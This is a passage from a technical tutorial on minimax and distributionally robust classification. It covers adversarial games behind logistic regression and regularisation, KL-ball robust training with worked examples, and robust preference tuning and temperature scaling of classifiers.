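| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.203 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.6 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The value of 0.611 is the sum of 0.526 nats of log loss on the recorded labels and a penalty of 0.085. The cautious predictor thus fits the sample slightly worse than the plain one, which loses 0.500 nats. But if the sample overstated the agreement and the true average is 0.4, the cautious predictor does better, losing 0.611 nats compared with 0.639 for the plain one. It does worse if the sample understated the agreement. At a true average of 0.8, for example, it loses 0.441 nats and the plain one loses 0.362.

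A slack of 0.2 is plausible. Mazuelas and colleagues set the slack from a confidence interval whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. For this feature and 95% confidence, their formula gives a slack of 0.2 at about 185 examples.

### Which slack gives which penalty

The penalty came from the step where the adversary used its slack to make $\theta\cdot w$ small, so changing the constraint on the slack changes the penalty. If the adversary must keep $\|\mathbb E_p\phi-\tau\|\le\varepsilon$ in some norm, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest value of $\theta\cdot u$ over vectors $u$ of norm at most one.

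| Adversary's freedom | Penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| each average may miss by $\lambda_j$ | $\sum_j\lambda_j\lvert\theta_j\rvert$ (L1) | sets some to exactly zero |
| the vector of misses has length at most $\beta$ | $\beta\|\theta\|_2$ | shrinks all, and can set all to zero together |
| each group of misses has its own maximum length | sum of the groups' lengths | sets whole groups to zero |
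| any miss $u$, at a charge of $\|u\|_2^2/(2\alpha)$ | $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ | shrinks all, seldom to exactly zero |

The first row explains why L1 penalties produce sparse models. If the adversary's average for a feature lies strictly inside the permitted interval, the constraint doesn't limit the adversary, so the feature's weight is zero. In the example, this happens once the slack exceeds 0.6. The penalty doesn't depend on log loss, and *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) notes the same sparsity for classifiers that minimise the worst-case error rate. Mazuelas and colleagues suggest starting with a very long list of features and keeping only those with nonzero weights for prediction.

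Individual slacks also let us penalise features differently. A feature whose average is poorly estimated from the sample should get more slack, and hence a larger penalty. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, recommend slack proportional to each feature's standard deviation in the sample. They point out that this is equivalent to rescaling every feature to unit variance and then penalising all weights equally, which statisticians commonly do. Statisticians also commonly leave the intercepts unpenalised, which in the game means that the adversary must reproduce the class frequencies exactly.

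The last row of the table is the penalty practitioners probably use most, known as ridge or weight decay, and it corresponds least directly to the game. Farnia and Tse associate ridge regression with Euclidean slack, but the penalty in their theorem is the unsquared length of the weight vector, as in the second row. Dudík and colleagues distinguish the squared and unsquared penalties. The squared penalty corresponds to an adversary who may miss the averages by any amount but is penalized in proportion to the square of the miss. *Constrained Approximate Maximum Entropy Learning of Markov Random Fields* (2012) describes the same correspondence for conditional random fields, which extend logistic regression to predict many related labels at once.

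The two versions can produce the same predictor. In the example, a squared penalty with $\alpha=0.472$ also gives a weight of 0.424. The minimised objective is now 0.568 nats, but this is not a worst-case loss because the adversary's penalty has been subtracted from it. If the true average differs from 0.6 by $u$, the expected loss is at most $0.568+u^2/0.944$. For $u=0.2$, this bound is again 0.611.

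### Why the input distribution stays fixed

Mazuelas and colleagues also solve the game without the first condition, so that the adversary can choose how often each input occurs. The predictor still has the exponential form, but the dual problem for the weights becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \ \max_x\,\log Z(\theta,x)\;-\;\theta\cdot\tau\;+\;\sum_j\lambda_j|\theta_j| .$$

The average of the log-partition function over the training inputs has turned into its maximum over all possible inputs.

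Letting the adversary control the inputs can change the answer. In the earlier example of ten emails, the feature "contains *invoice* and is spam" averaged 0.4, and the value with fixed inputs was 0.597 nats. An adversary that controls the inputs can make 80% of emails contain *invoice* and half of those spam, which keeps the average at 0.4. The best weight is then zero, the predictor gives every email a 0.5 probability of being spam, and the value rises to 0.693 nats.

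Adding a second feature, "contains *invoice* and is not spam", fixes this. Its average is 0.1, and the two averages together force half of the emails to contain the word, so the value returns to 0.597. However, with one indicator per word and label, the averages determine only how common each word is, not which words occur together. An adversary who controls the inputs can therefore still invent emails with awkward combinations of words.

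The maximum also takes a lot of computation, since it requires a check at every possible input. Farnia and Tse give the example of predicting a trait from three million positions in the genome, each with three possible values, which makes $3^{3{,}000{,}000}$ inputs. In their experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues approximate the maximum by checking only the inputs in the training sample. This approximation is unnecessary when the input distribution is fixed, because the sum has one term per training example. *MRCpy* (2021), a software library for these classifiers, offers both versions.

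As the first section mentioned, a set tied to the sample's inputs cannot contain the true distribution. Farnia and Tse argue that this is acceptable because a classifier only needs the label probabilities given the input, so the sample's inputs only have to be good enough for estimating the weights. Bondugula and colleagues instead fix the input distribution at the true one. The set can then contain the true distribution, but the average log-partition function is unknown, so they estimate it from the training inputs. A later section on generalisation bounds covers how much this matters for new data.

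### How features limit the adversary

Each feature adds a constraint, so adding features shrinks the adversary's set and lowers the value of the game. Suppose that in the $\pm1$ example the label agrees with $x$ 90% of the time when $x=1$ and 70% of the time when $x=-1$, which averages to the same 80%. With $xy$ as the only feature, the predictor assigns agreement a probability of 0.8 in both cases. If the label $y$ is added as a second feature, with its sample average of 0.2, the two averages allow only one pair of agreement rates, 90% and 70%. The predictor then uses these rates, and the value falls from 0.500 to 0.468 nats.

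The logistic form therefore follows from the game, but the modeller has to choose the features. Adding squares and products of pixel values, for example, gives a curved decision boundary. The extra features also lower the value of the game, but this lower value is misleading if they reflect chance patterns in the sample.

Dudík and colleagues met this problem when they estimated where bird species live from recorded sightings, often a hundred or fewer. Their adversary chooses a distribution over map cells, with no labels, but the duality is the same. Some of their features indicated whether a variable such as average temperature exceeded a threshold, with one feature for every possible threshold. Matching all of these exactly forces the estimate to put all its probability on environmental values that occur in the sightings. A sample average also almost never equals the true average, so the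 true distribution violates exact constraints. Slack makes it safer to use many features, since with L1 regularisation their bound on the extra loss grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

Farnia and Tse choose features by looking for the subset of $k$ input features whose game has the lowest value. If the class frequencies are fixed, this subset has the largest worst-case mutual information with the label. Searching all subsets is impractical, so they replace the limit on the number of features with an L1-type penalty, which for log loss gives L1-regularised logistic regression. They conclude that this method maximises worst-case mutual information. That seems a little strong, because the penalty only approximates the limit and may select a different subset.

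### Starting from a default other than uniform

Where the constraints have no influence, the predictor defaults to the uniform distribution, which isn't always sensible. If one email in a thousand is fraudulent, or if an older model already exists, a modeller may prefer to start from a reference distribution $q_0(y\mid x)$.

As in the last section, the game then scores the predictor relative to the reference, and the optimal prediction is the member of the set closest to it. With constraints on feature averages, that prediction has the form

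$$q_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ q_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)} .$$

In the software, this means adding $\log q_0$ to the score as a fixed offset. The penalty now pulls the predictor towards $q_0$ instead of uniform. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* uses a conditional reference, and Dudík and colleagues use an unconditional one as their default estimate.

Suppose the $\pm1$ example again has a slack of 0.2, but the reference is now an older model that gives agreement a probability of 0.95. The adversary's set allows agreement rates from 70% to 90%. The closest to 95% is 90%, so the predictor predicts 0.9, whereas the uniform default led to 0.7. Its log loss is at least 0.021 nats lower than the older model's, whichever distribution in the set is true. But if the true rate is 70%, its log loss is 0.765 nats, worse than predicting 0.5 every time. The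 guarantee is relative to the older model, so it is of little use if that model is poor.

### Neural networks

A neural network classifier usually ends with a layer that computes linear scores from the previous layer's outputs and converts them to probabilities with the same exponential formula. If the earlier layers are frozen, their outputs are a list of features, and the derivation applies. Fitting the final layer is then a convex problem, and its solution is the minimax predictor against an adversary who must roughly match the averages of those outputs for each label. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) mentions the last layers of a network as one source of features.

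Bondugula and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in the scores, but the scores depend on the network's earlier layers in a complicated way. The loss is therefore not convex in those layers' weights, and gradient descent may not find the best weights when training the whole network. Bondugula and colleagues train entire ResNet-type image networks this way. For log loss, the procedure gives the ordinary gradient, because the worst-case distribution coincides with the predictor's own probabilities.

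The adversary's set also changes during training, because every update to the earlier layers changes the features and therefore the averages the adversary has to match. Lowering the loss means searching for features that leave the adversary little choice on this sample, and a large network can find features that separate the recorded labels almost perfectly. A confidence interval for features chosen in advance doesn't account for this search.

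In practice the slack may be too small even for fixed features. Bondugula and colleagues chose a slack of $10^{-5}$ standard deviations by grid search. For 5,000 features, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root rule that Mazuelas and colleagues use gives a multiplier of about 0.01, which is roughly a thousand times as large.

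## What can the adversary do inside a KL ball around the training sample?

Inside a KL ball around the training sample, the adversary can change how much each recorded example counts, but it can't change the example itself. This is almost the reverse of the last section, where the adversary could relabel the training inputs but, in most versions, couldn't change how often each input occurred.

Let $\hat P$ be the distribution that gives each of the $n$ training examples probability $1/n$. The ambiguity set is

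$$\mathcal U_\rho=\{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)\le\rho\},$$

where $\rho$ is the radius. The divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an input and label that don't occur together in the sample. So $Q$ can only be a list of weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ on the recorded examples, and its divergence is $\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)$.

If no input occurs twice, the adversary can therefore never change a label. It can shift the label proportions only at inputs that appear in the sample with different labels. If the same email occurs ten times, eight times as spam, the adversary can put more weight on the other two copies. The next section covers KL balls that let the adversary change the label probabilities at every input.

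Since an unrestricted predictor could simply memorise the sample, the predictor has to choose from a restricted family again, such as logistic regression with weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U_\rho}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \ell_i(\theta)=-\log q_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This is an instance of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means choosing a model to minimise its worst expected loss over an ambiguity set.

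Suppose the adversary puts all its weight evenly on a fraction $\kappa$ of the examples. The divergence is then $\log(1/\kappa)$, which is 0.69 nats for half of the sample and 2.30 for a tenth. So the worst-case loss at radius $\rho$ is at least the average loss on any part of the sample that contains a fraction $e^{-\rho}$ or more of the examples, even if that part wasn't specified in advance.

### A dual problem with one variable

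The inner maximum has a simple formula, which avoids a slow search over $n$ weights for every candidate $\theta$. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive it by optimising over likelihood ratios. For a finite sample, it also follows from the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

Pick any $\beta>0$ and let $Q_\beta$ be the distribution with weights proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\beta)$ and rearranging gives, for every $Q$ on the sample,

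$$\mathbb E_Q\,\ell=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)+\beta\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\beta}\Bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\beta).$$

Inside the ball, the first term is at most $\beta\rho$, and the last term can only lower the total. The other two therefore give an upper bound on the adversary's loss for each $\beta$. The bound is exact if the adversary plays $Q_\beta$ and this uses up the whole radius, so

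$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U_\rho}\mathbb E_Q\,\ell\;=\;\inf_{\beta>0}\ \Bigl\{\beta\rho+\beta\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\beta}\Bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

As $\beta$ falls from infinity towards zero, $Q_\beta$ goes from weighting all examples equally to concentrating on those with the largest loss. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the examples share the largest loss, the divergence of $Q_\beta$ approaches $\log(1/\kappa)$. For any radius smaller than this limit, some $\beta$ makes the bound exact. If the radius is larger, the adversary puts all its weight on the worst examples, and the bound approaches its infimum as $\beta$ goes to zero.

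For log loss, the exponential is a power of the probability the model gives the recorded label, $e^{\ell_i/\beta}=q_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, an example whose recorded label gets probability 0.1 has nine times the weight of one whose label gets 0.9. At $\beta=0.5$, it has 81 times the weight.

Hu and Hong show that if the loss is convex in the model's weights, the dual objective is jointly convex in those weights and $\beta$. Robust logistic regression is therefore a convex problem with one more variable than ordinary logistic regression.

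When the ball surrounds a full distribution instead of a finite sample, the worst-case loss can be infinite. This happens at every positive radius, however small, if the average of $e^{\ell/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta > 0$. A heavy-tailed feature such as wealth can cause this in logistic regression, because the log loss on a misclassified example grows roughly in proportion to the features. The worst-case loss around a finite sample is always finite, but in such a case it may not converge as the sample grows.

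### Ten examples and one mistake

Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten examples right, and we count errors instead of using log loss. The radius is 0.0923 nats. The adversary gains nothing from treating the nine correct examples differently, so it gives each the same weight and moves the rest to the mistake. If the mistake has total weight $r$, the divergence is

$$r\log\frac{r}{0.1}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{0.9},$$

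which reaches 0.0923 at $r=0.25$. The worst-case error rate is therefore 25%, compared with 10% on the sample. Each correct example now has weight 0.083, a third of the mistake's weight.

The dual gives the same answer. A weight ratio of 3 means $e^{1/\beta}=3$, so $\beta=0.910$, and the objective is $0.910\times(0.0923+\ln 1.2)=0.25$.

| Mistakes out of ten | Error rate on the sample | Worst-case error rate at radius 0.0923 |
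|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.711 |

The worst-case error rate depends only on how many mistakes the classifier makes on the sample, not on which examples it gets wrong. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes also has a lower worst-case error rate, so a robust learner and an ordinary one would choose the same classifier.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this in general, for KL and a wider class of divergences. If the loss counts errors, the worst-case risk strictly increases with the ordinary risk as long as the worst-case risk is below 1, so the two have the same minimisers. To see why for KL, suppose one classifier has ordinary error $p$ and worst-case error $r < 1$, and a second has a higher ordinary error $p'$. If $r > p'$, the adversary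 can raise the second classifier's error to $r$ without using the whole radius, because $p'$ is closer to $r$ than $p$ is, so it can push the error past $r$. If $r \le p'$, any increase from $p'$ exceeds $r$.

The worst-case error reaches 1 once the ordinary error is at least $e^{-\rho}$, which is 91% at this radius, and beyond that point the robust criterion no longer distinguishes between classifiers. Hu and Hong had already proved a version of the result for problems that minimise the probability of a bad event, and they welcomed it because it makes the robust problem no harder than the original. Hu and colleagues saw it as a drawback. People adopt the robust criterion because they expect the data to change, but when the loss counts errors, it selects the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the data they already have. The same applies to choosing a penalty or another setting by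 its worst-case validation error.

### The same classifier may need far more data

Despite the equivalence, robust learning may still need more data than ordinary learning, because a small difference in ordinary error can become a large difference in the worst case, particularly when errors are rare. At a radius of 0.0923, an ordinary error of one in a thousand becomes a worst-case error of 3.5%, and one in a million becomes 1.1%.

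*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives bounds on how many examples are enough to bring the worst-case error within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, for a family of divergences indexed by a number $k>1$. The chi-squared divergence, which averages squared changes in weight, is the case $k=2$, and KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1.

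If some classifier in the family makes no errors, ordinary learning requires a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For any fixed positive radius, the robust guarantee requires $1/\varepsilon^{k/(k-1)}$ up to a constant factor, which is $1/\varepsilon^2$ for chi-squared ($k=2$) and $1/\varepsilon^{11}$ at $k=1.1$. If no classifier is perfect, the ordinary rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the robust rate has the same exponent for $k\ge 2$. The best earlier upper bound for chi-squared in that setting was $1/\varepsilon^4$. Ordinary training achieves the new rates up to logarithmic factors, so the only extra requirement is more data.

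The KL case remains open, but Aigner-Horev and colleagues suggest that the number of examples needed to keep the worst-case error below $\varepsilon$ may not be bounded by any power of $1/\varepsilon$. The exponent's growth as $k$ approaches 1 also points that way. They show that for very small $p$, a KL adversary can raise an error rate of $p$ to about $\rho/\log(1/p)$, so the ordinary error has to fall roughly like $e^{-\rho/\varepsilon}$ to keep the worst case below $\varepsilon$. At a radius of 0.0923, a worst case of 1% requires an ordinary error of about one in 2.8 million under KL, compared with about one in 2,000 under their version of chi-squared.

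### What changes under log loss

The argument above depends on the loss taking only two values, so it doesn't apply to the surrogates for the error count, such as log loss, that people usually train classifiers on. Hu and colleagues prove two further results for these losses.

Their first result assumes that the predictor can be any function and that the ball is centred on the true distribution, as if there were unlimited data. The surrogate must treat the classes symmetrically and be calibrated, meaning that minimising it over all functions gives the most probable label at every input. The function defining the divergence must be differentiable. Log loss and KL satisfy these conditions. The robust predictor then favours the same label as the ordinary one wherever the adversary leaves some weight. For KL and a bounded loss, this is everywhere that data can occur.

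For log loss, we can solve for the predictor. At a given input, the true distribution usually allows more than one label, so the adversary can shift weight between them. Its label probabilities are proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,q(y\mid x)^{-1/\beta}$. The predictor's best response is to report those probabilities, and the two match when

$$q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)} .$$

The exponent is between 0 and 1, so it pulls the probabilities together without changing their order. At $\beta=1$, a true spam probability of 0.8 becomes 0.67. If every email has a spam probability of 0.8, $\beta=1$ corresponds to a radius of 0.049 nats, and 0.67 gives the distribution in the ball with the largest entropy, as the earlier theorem requires. At a radius of 0.223 nats or more, the ball includes the fair coin, and the predictor no longer favours either label.

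So the robust predictor makes the same decisions, but with less confidence. This doesn't help someone who only needs to filter spam, but it matters more to someone who uses the probabilities, because the worst-case log loss is lower.

The second result drops the assumptions of unlimited data and arbitrary functions. It covers binary classifiers from any family that gradient methods can train, including linear models and neural networks. Every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that never decreases as the example's original loss increases. For KL, this factor is proportional to $e^{\ell/\beta}$. The right $\beta$ depends on the solution, so the steeper loss isn't known until the problem is solved.

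In binary logistic regression, if $m$ is the score in favour of the recorded label, the log loss is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})$, so $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-m}$. Minimising the robust objective at $\beta=1$ is therefore the same as minimising the average of $e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises.

The example also shows that the robust model is sensitive to outliers. A data point with a score of $-5$ influences the model about twice as much as one on the decision boundary under log loss, but 148 times as much under exponential loss. If a typing error caused that score, the robust model shifts to fit the error. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the harm from this sensitivity outweighs the benefit of robustness.

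### Restricting the adversary to groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. They propose dividing the examples into groups and letting the adversary change only the groups' frequencies. For example, if the data come from several hospitals, each hospital's share of the patients could change while the patients within each hospital stay much the same. The dual still holds, with the average loss in each group replacing the loss on each example.

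Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 20% of emails, which are split between two mailboxes. The first misclassifies 20% of each mailbox. The second misclassifies 10% of the larger mailbox, which holds 80% of the emails, and 60% of the smaller one. In a KL ball of radius 0.0923, an adversary who can reweight individual emails can raise either classifier's error to at most 38.7%. An adversary who can only reweight whole mailboxes can raise the smaller mailbox's share from 20% to at most 38.7%. This leaves the first classifier's error at 20% but raises the second's to 29.4%, so the first now has the lower worst-case error.

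Hu and colleagues tested the remedy with linear models trained on log loss, using a radius of 0.5 and averaging over 50 random splits of each dataset. In one set of tests, the groups were the classes, so the shift was in class frequencies, which a later section covers. The table gives the percentage error rate on ordinary test data, then under the worst class frequencies in the ball.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ball over examples | Ball over classes |
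|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| blood | 22.4 / 62.3 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 33.4 / 36.7 |
| satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

On every one of the eight datasets except Satimage, the ball over classes gave the lowest error under the worst class frequencies, though usually with a higher ordinary error. The ball over examples raised the ordinary error on all eight datasets and lowered the worst-case error on only two. These tests favour the group method to some extent, because they measure error under the kind of shift that the group method trained for. In practice, someone has to guess the right groups before the shift happens.

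### When the ball over examples does change the model

The table also shows that the equivalence has limits, since robust and ordinary training don't always lead to the same decisions. On satimage, the errors in the first two columns differ by more than five points. Linear models can't represent every function, so extra weight on some examples changes their decisions on others.

A restricted family can change for better or worse. The four models below predict the same ten examples, and the last column gives the worst-case log loss at a KL radius of 0.05.

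| Model | Probability given to the recorded labels | Error rate | Average log loss | Worst-case log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all ten | 0% | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| B | 0.8 on eight, 0.2 on two | 20% | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| C | 0.95 on nine, 0.02 on one | 10% | 0.437 | 0.849 |
| D | 0.6 on seven, 0.4 on three | 30% | 0.632 | 0.693 |

If the family contains only A and B, ordinary training selects B and robust training selects A, which makes no errors. If it contains only C and D, robust training selects D because C makes one confident mistake, even though D makes three times as many mistakes. Hu and colleagues' theorem for counted errors doesn't rule out either change, since both models were chosen by log loss.

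The method works if the aim is a low log loss under reweighting. When Hu and colleagues scored the methods by the loss used in training, each did best on the criterion it had optimised. Their objection therefore applies mainly to people who train on log loss but care about classification errors.

Another defence of the ball starts from a small radius. For large $\beta$, the logarithm in the dual is approximately $\bar\ell/\beta+\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\beta^2)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. Minimising over $\beta$ then gives

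$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U_\rho}\mathbb E_Q\,\ell\ \approx\ \bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} .$$

Hu and Hong show that this approximation is exact when the losses follow a normal distribution. For model B it gives 0.676 nats, compared with the exact 0.688. So a small KL ball penalises models whose loss varies a lot between examples. When the loss counts errors, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the error rate, so the penalty adds no information beyond the error rate. Under log loss, two models with the same average loss can have very different variances.

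Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi use this connection to guard against chance variation in the sample rather than a change in the population, so they shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$, as Hu and colleagues explain. A radius of $1.92/n$, for example, adds 1.96 standard errors to the average loss, which gives the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. With 10,000 examples, that radius is only 0.0002 nats. The penalty vanishes as the sample grows, so the method eventually agrees with ordinary training. That suits its purpose, but a radius chosen this way offers almost no protection if the population changes.

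### Training on large samples

The dual is easy to minimise when every step uses the whole sample, but neural network training uses small random batches. Because of the logarithm, an example's correct weight depends on the losses of all $n$ examples, and a batch includes only a few of them. Computing the weights within the batch therefore biases the gradient. If the batch has one example, that example always gets weight 1, and the procedure becomes ordinary training.

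The exponentials can also overflow. At $\beta=0.01$, $e^{\ell/\beta}$ is too large for single precision once the loss reaches 0.89 nats, which happens whenever the recorded label gets a probability below 41%. Programs can avoid this when they evaluate the full logarithm, but methods that drop the logarithm to remove the bias have to handle the raw exponentials.

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the divergence slightly to avoid both problems. They fix $\beta$ in advance, which amounts to charging the adversary for divergence instead of limiting it, and then minimise

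$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl\{\alpha+\frac{\beta}{c}\log\bigl(1+c\,e^{(\ell_i-\alpha)/\beta}\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

over the model and an extra number $\alpha$. This is a plain average, so a random batch gives an unbiased gradient. The small constant $c$ prevents any example from getting more than $1/c$ times its original weight. As $c$ goes to zero, the objective approaches the original one up to a constant, but it also becomes less smooth, which slows training down.

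The experiment used 20,640 California housing records and a linear model that predicted prices under squared error. With batches of 1,000, the new method and the batch-weighted one performed about equally well. With batches of 10 or 100, the new method usually reached a lower worst-case loss. Setting $c=0.001$ gave the best compromise between accuracy and speed.

Gladin and colleagues also trained an image classifier with log loss on handwritten digits, after corrupting 25% of the labels. In the setting with the smallest penalties, the robust objective ended at 1.35 with the new method and $c=0.01$, compared with 1.79 for an existing method that uses raw exponentials. The adversary in that test could also alter the images for a penalty, so its choices extended beyond a KL ball around the sample. Both results mainly concern how well the methods solve the robust problem, and a lower objective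 doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

### Preference tuning of language models

Developers often tune language models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. They usually model that choice with a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' scores, so fitting it is binary classification under log loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on this loss. It scores a response by how much more probable it is under the tuned model than under the original.

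An adversary inside a KL ball around the comparisons would give the most weight to those where the model disagrees with the recorded choice. This may help if such comparisons become more common after training, but it does harm if annotators clicked on the wrong response. Protecting against noisy choices therefore takes a different kind of reweighting. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) cites DrDPO, a 2025 method that applies robust reweighting to DPO to address noisy data.

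Their own method uses the exponential weights at a later stage, when the language model generates responses and learns from rewards. It divides each response into at most eight spans, cutting where the model was unsure of the next token. The adversary then reweights the spans within a KL ball of radius 0.01. The losses come from a reinforcement learning algorithm and are not log losses, but the dual is the same. At this radius, the adversary can raise the weight of the worst tenth of the spans from 10% to only about 14.5%.

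Jin and colleagues also tried a chi-squared ball, for which they minimise the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They compared both versions with reinforced token optimisation (RTO), the same training procedure without an adversary. The table shows the percentage of coding problems that Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, solved at the first attempt.

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
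|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 87.80 | 60.60 | 37.84 |
| RTO with KL ball | 85.37 | 70.20 | 40.54 |
| RTO with chi-squared ball | 88.41 | 69.00 | 39.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.76 | 69.40 | 40.54 |
| DPO | 78.05 | 70.60 | 24.13 |

The KL-ball method beat RTO on two of the three coding benchmarks, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, but did worse on HumanEval. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, matched the KL-ball method on LiveCodeBench and came within a point of it on the other two, so much of the method's ten-point gain over RTO on MBPP may reflect how poorly RTO did there. On mathematics problems, with Llama3-8B trained on 10,000 examples, the robust methods gained up to 5.5 percentage points over RTO, and the KL-ball method took 17% longer to train than RTO.

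## What if the adversary may change the label probabilities themselves?

An adversary that can only reweight recorded examples can't change the label of an input that occurs once. To let it do so, we need an estimate of the label probabilities at each input, which any trained classifier provides. Call this nominal distribution $\hat p(y\mid x)$. At input $x$, the adversary may now choose any label distribution $p$ with

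$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\rho .$$

Suppose first that the predictor may answer with any distribution. The ball is convex and closed, so by the earlier theorem the predictor should report the member with the largest entropy. To find it, charge the adversary a price $\beta$ per nat of divergence. The adversary then maximises

$$H(p)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)=(1+\beta)\,H(p)+\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\hat p(y),$$

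and the solution is

$$q^*(y)\ \propto\ \hat p(y)^{1/T},\qquad T=1+\frac1\beta .$$

The predictor therefore raises the nominal probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to one. The last section derived the same formula for a ball around the true distribution of inputs and labels, with $\beta/(1+\beta)$ in place of $1/T$. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) derives it to flatten a generative model's distribution before removing memorised data from it, and calls the operation tempering.

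### A nominal probability of 90%

Suppose the nominal distribution is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the radius is 0.0923 nats. The adversary can give the rarer label any probability from 0.3% to 25%. Entropy over this range is largest at 25%, so the optimal answer is $(0.75, 0.25)$. The odds fall from 9 to 3, so the nominal odds are raised to the power one half.

The guaranteed loss is the entropy of this answer, 0.562 nats. If the predictor reports $(0.9, 0.1)$ instead, the adversary again plays $(0.75, 0.25)$, and the expected loss is $0.75\times 0.105+0.25\times 2.303=0.655$ nats.

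| Radius | Power $1/T$ | Optimal answer | Guaranteed loss | Worst case of reporting $(0.9, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0.900, 0.100) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.035 | 2/3 | (0.812, 0.188) | 0.483 | 0.518 |
| 0.092 | 1/2 | (0.750, 0.250) | 0.562 | 0.655 |
| 0.253 | 1/4 | (0.634, 0.366) | 0.657 | 0.910 |
| 0.511 | 0 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.693 | 1.204 |

Apart from rounding, the last two columns differ by exactly the radius. The expected loss of reporting $\hat p$ is $H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)$, and the tempered distribution maximizes both terms over the ball. This is true for any number of labels, as long as the radius is at most the divergence of the uniform distribution from $\hat p$.

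If the nominal distribution is right, tempering the answer to $(0.75, 0.25)$ raises the expected loss from 0.325 to 0.398 nats. The tempered answer does better than the nominal one only if the rarer label's true probability is above 16.6%.

The case for tempering also depends on how we score the predictor. *Minimum Redundancy Coding for Uncertain Sources* (Baer, Rezaei and Charalambous, 2011) studies the same ball with code lengths in place of log losses. It points out that if the adversary maximises regret (the predictor's loss minus the loss of someone who knows $p$), the ideal answer is the nominal distribution. The regret of reporting $\hat p$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)$, which in the example reaches 0.0923 nats at both ends of the adversary's range. Any other answer has a larger regret at one end. For example, the tempered answer's regret is 0.27 nats at the lower end, where the rarer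 label's probability is only 0.3%.

This argument holds only if the ball does not reach a distribution that gives one label probability 1. The divergence of such a distribution from $\hat p$ equals the log loss on that label, an identity that *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (Bertsimas and Boucher, 2025) uses to build ambiguity sets from a classifier's loss. For the more common label, the divergence is $-\ln 0.9=0.105$ nats. At larger radii, the adversary's range on that side is cut off at probability 1, and the answer with the smallest worst-case regret moves somewhat towards the rarer label.

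### Temperature scaling

Practitioners already temper classifiers through temperature scaling, usually without thinking of it as a game. They divide a neural network's final scores, called logits, by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities, which raises the probabilities to the power $1/T$. In the example, $T$ is 2.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the tempered distribution as the one closest to the original, in KL divergence, among all those with a given entropy. The game is the same problem with the objective and constraint swapped, since it maximises the entropy for a fixed divergence. They trace versions of the result back to at least 1978 and state it for distributions with a single most probable label and no zero probabilities. They also show that entropy never falls as the temperature rises. Tempering keeps the labels in the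 same order of probability, so it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy.

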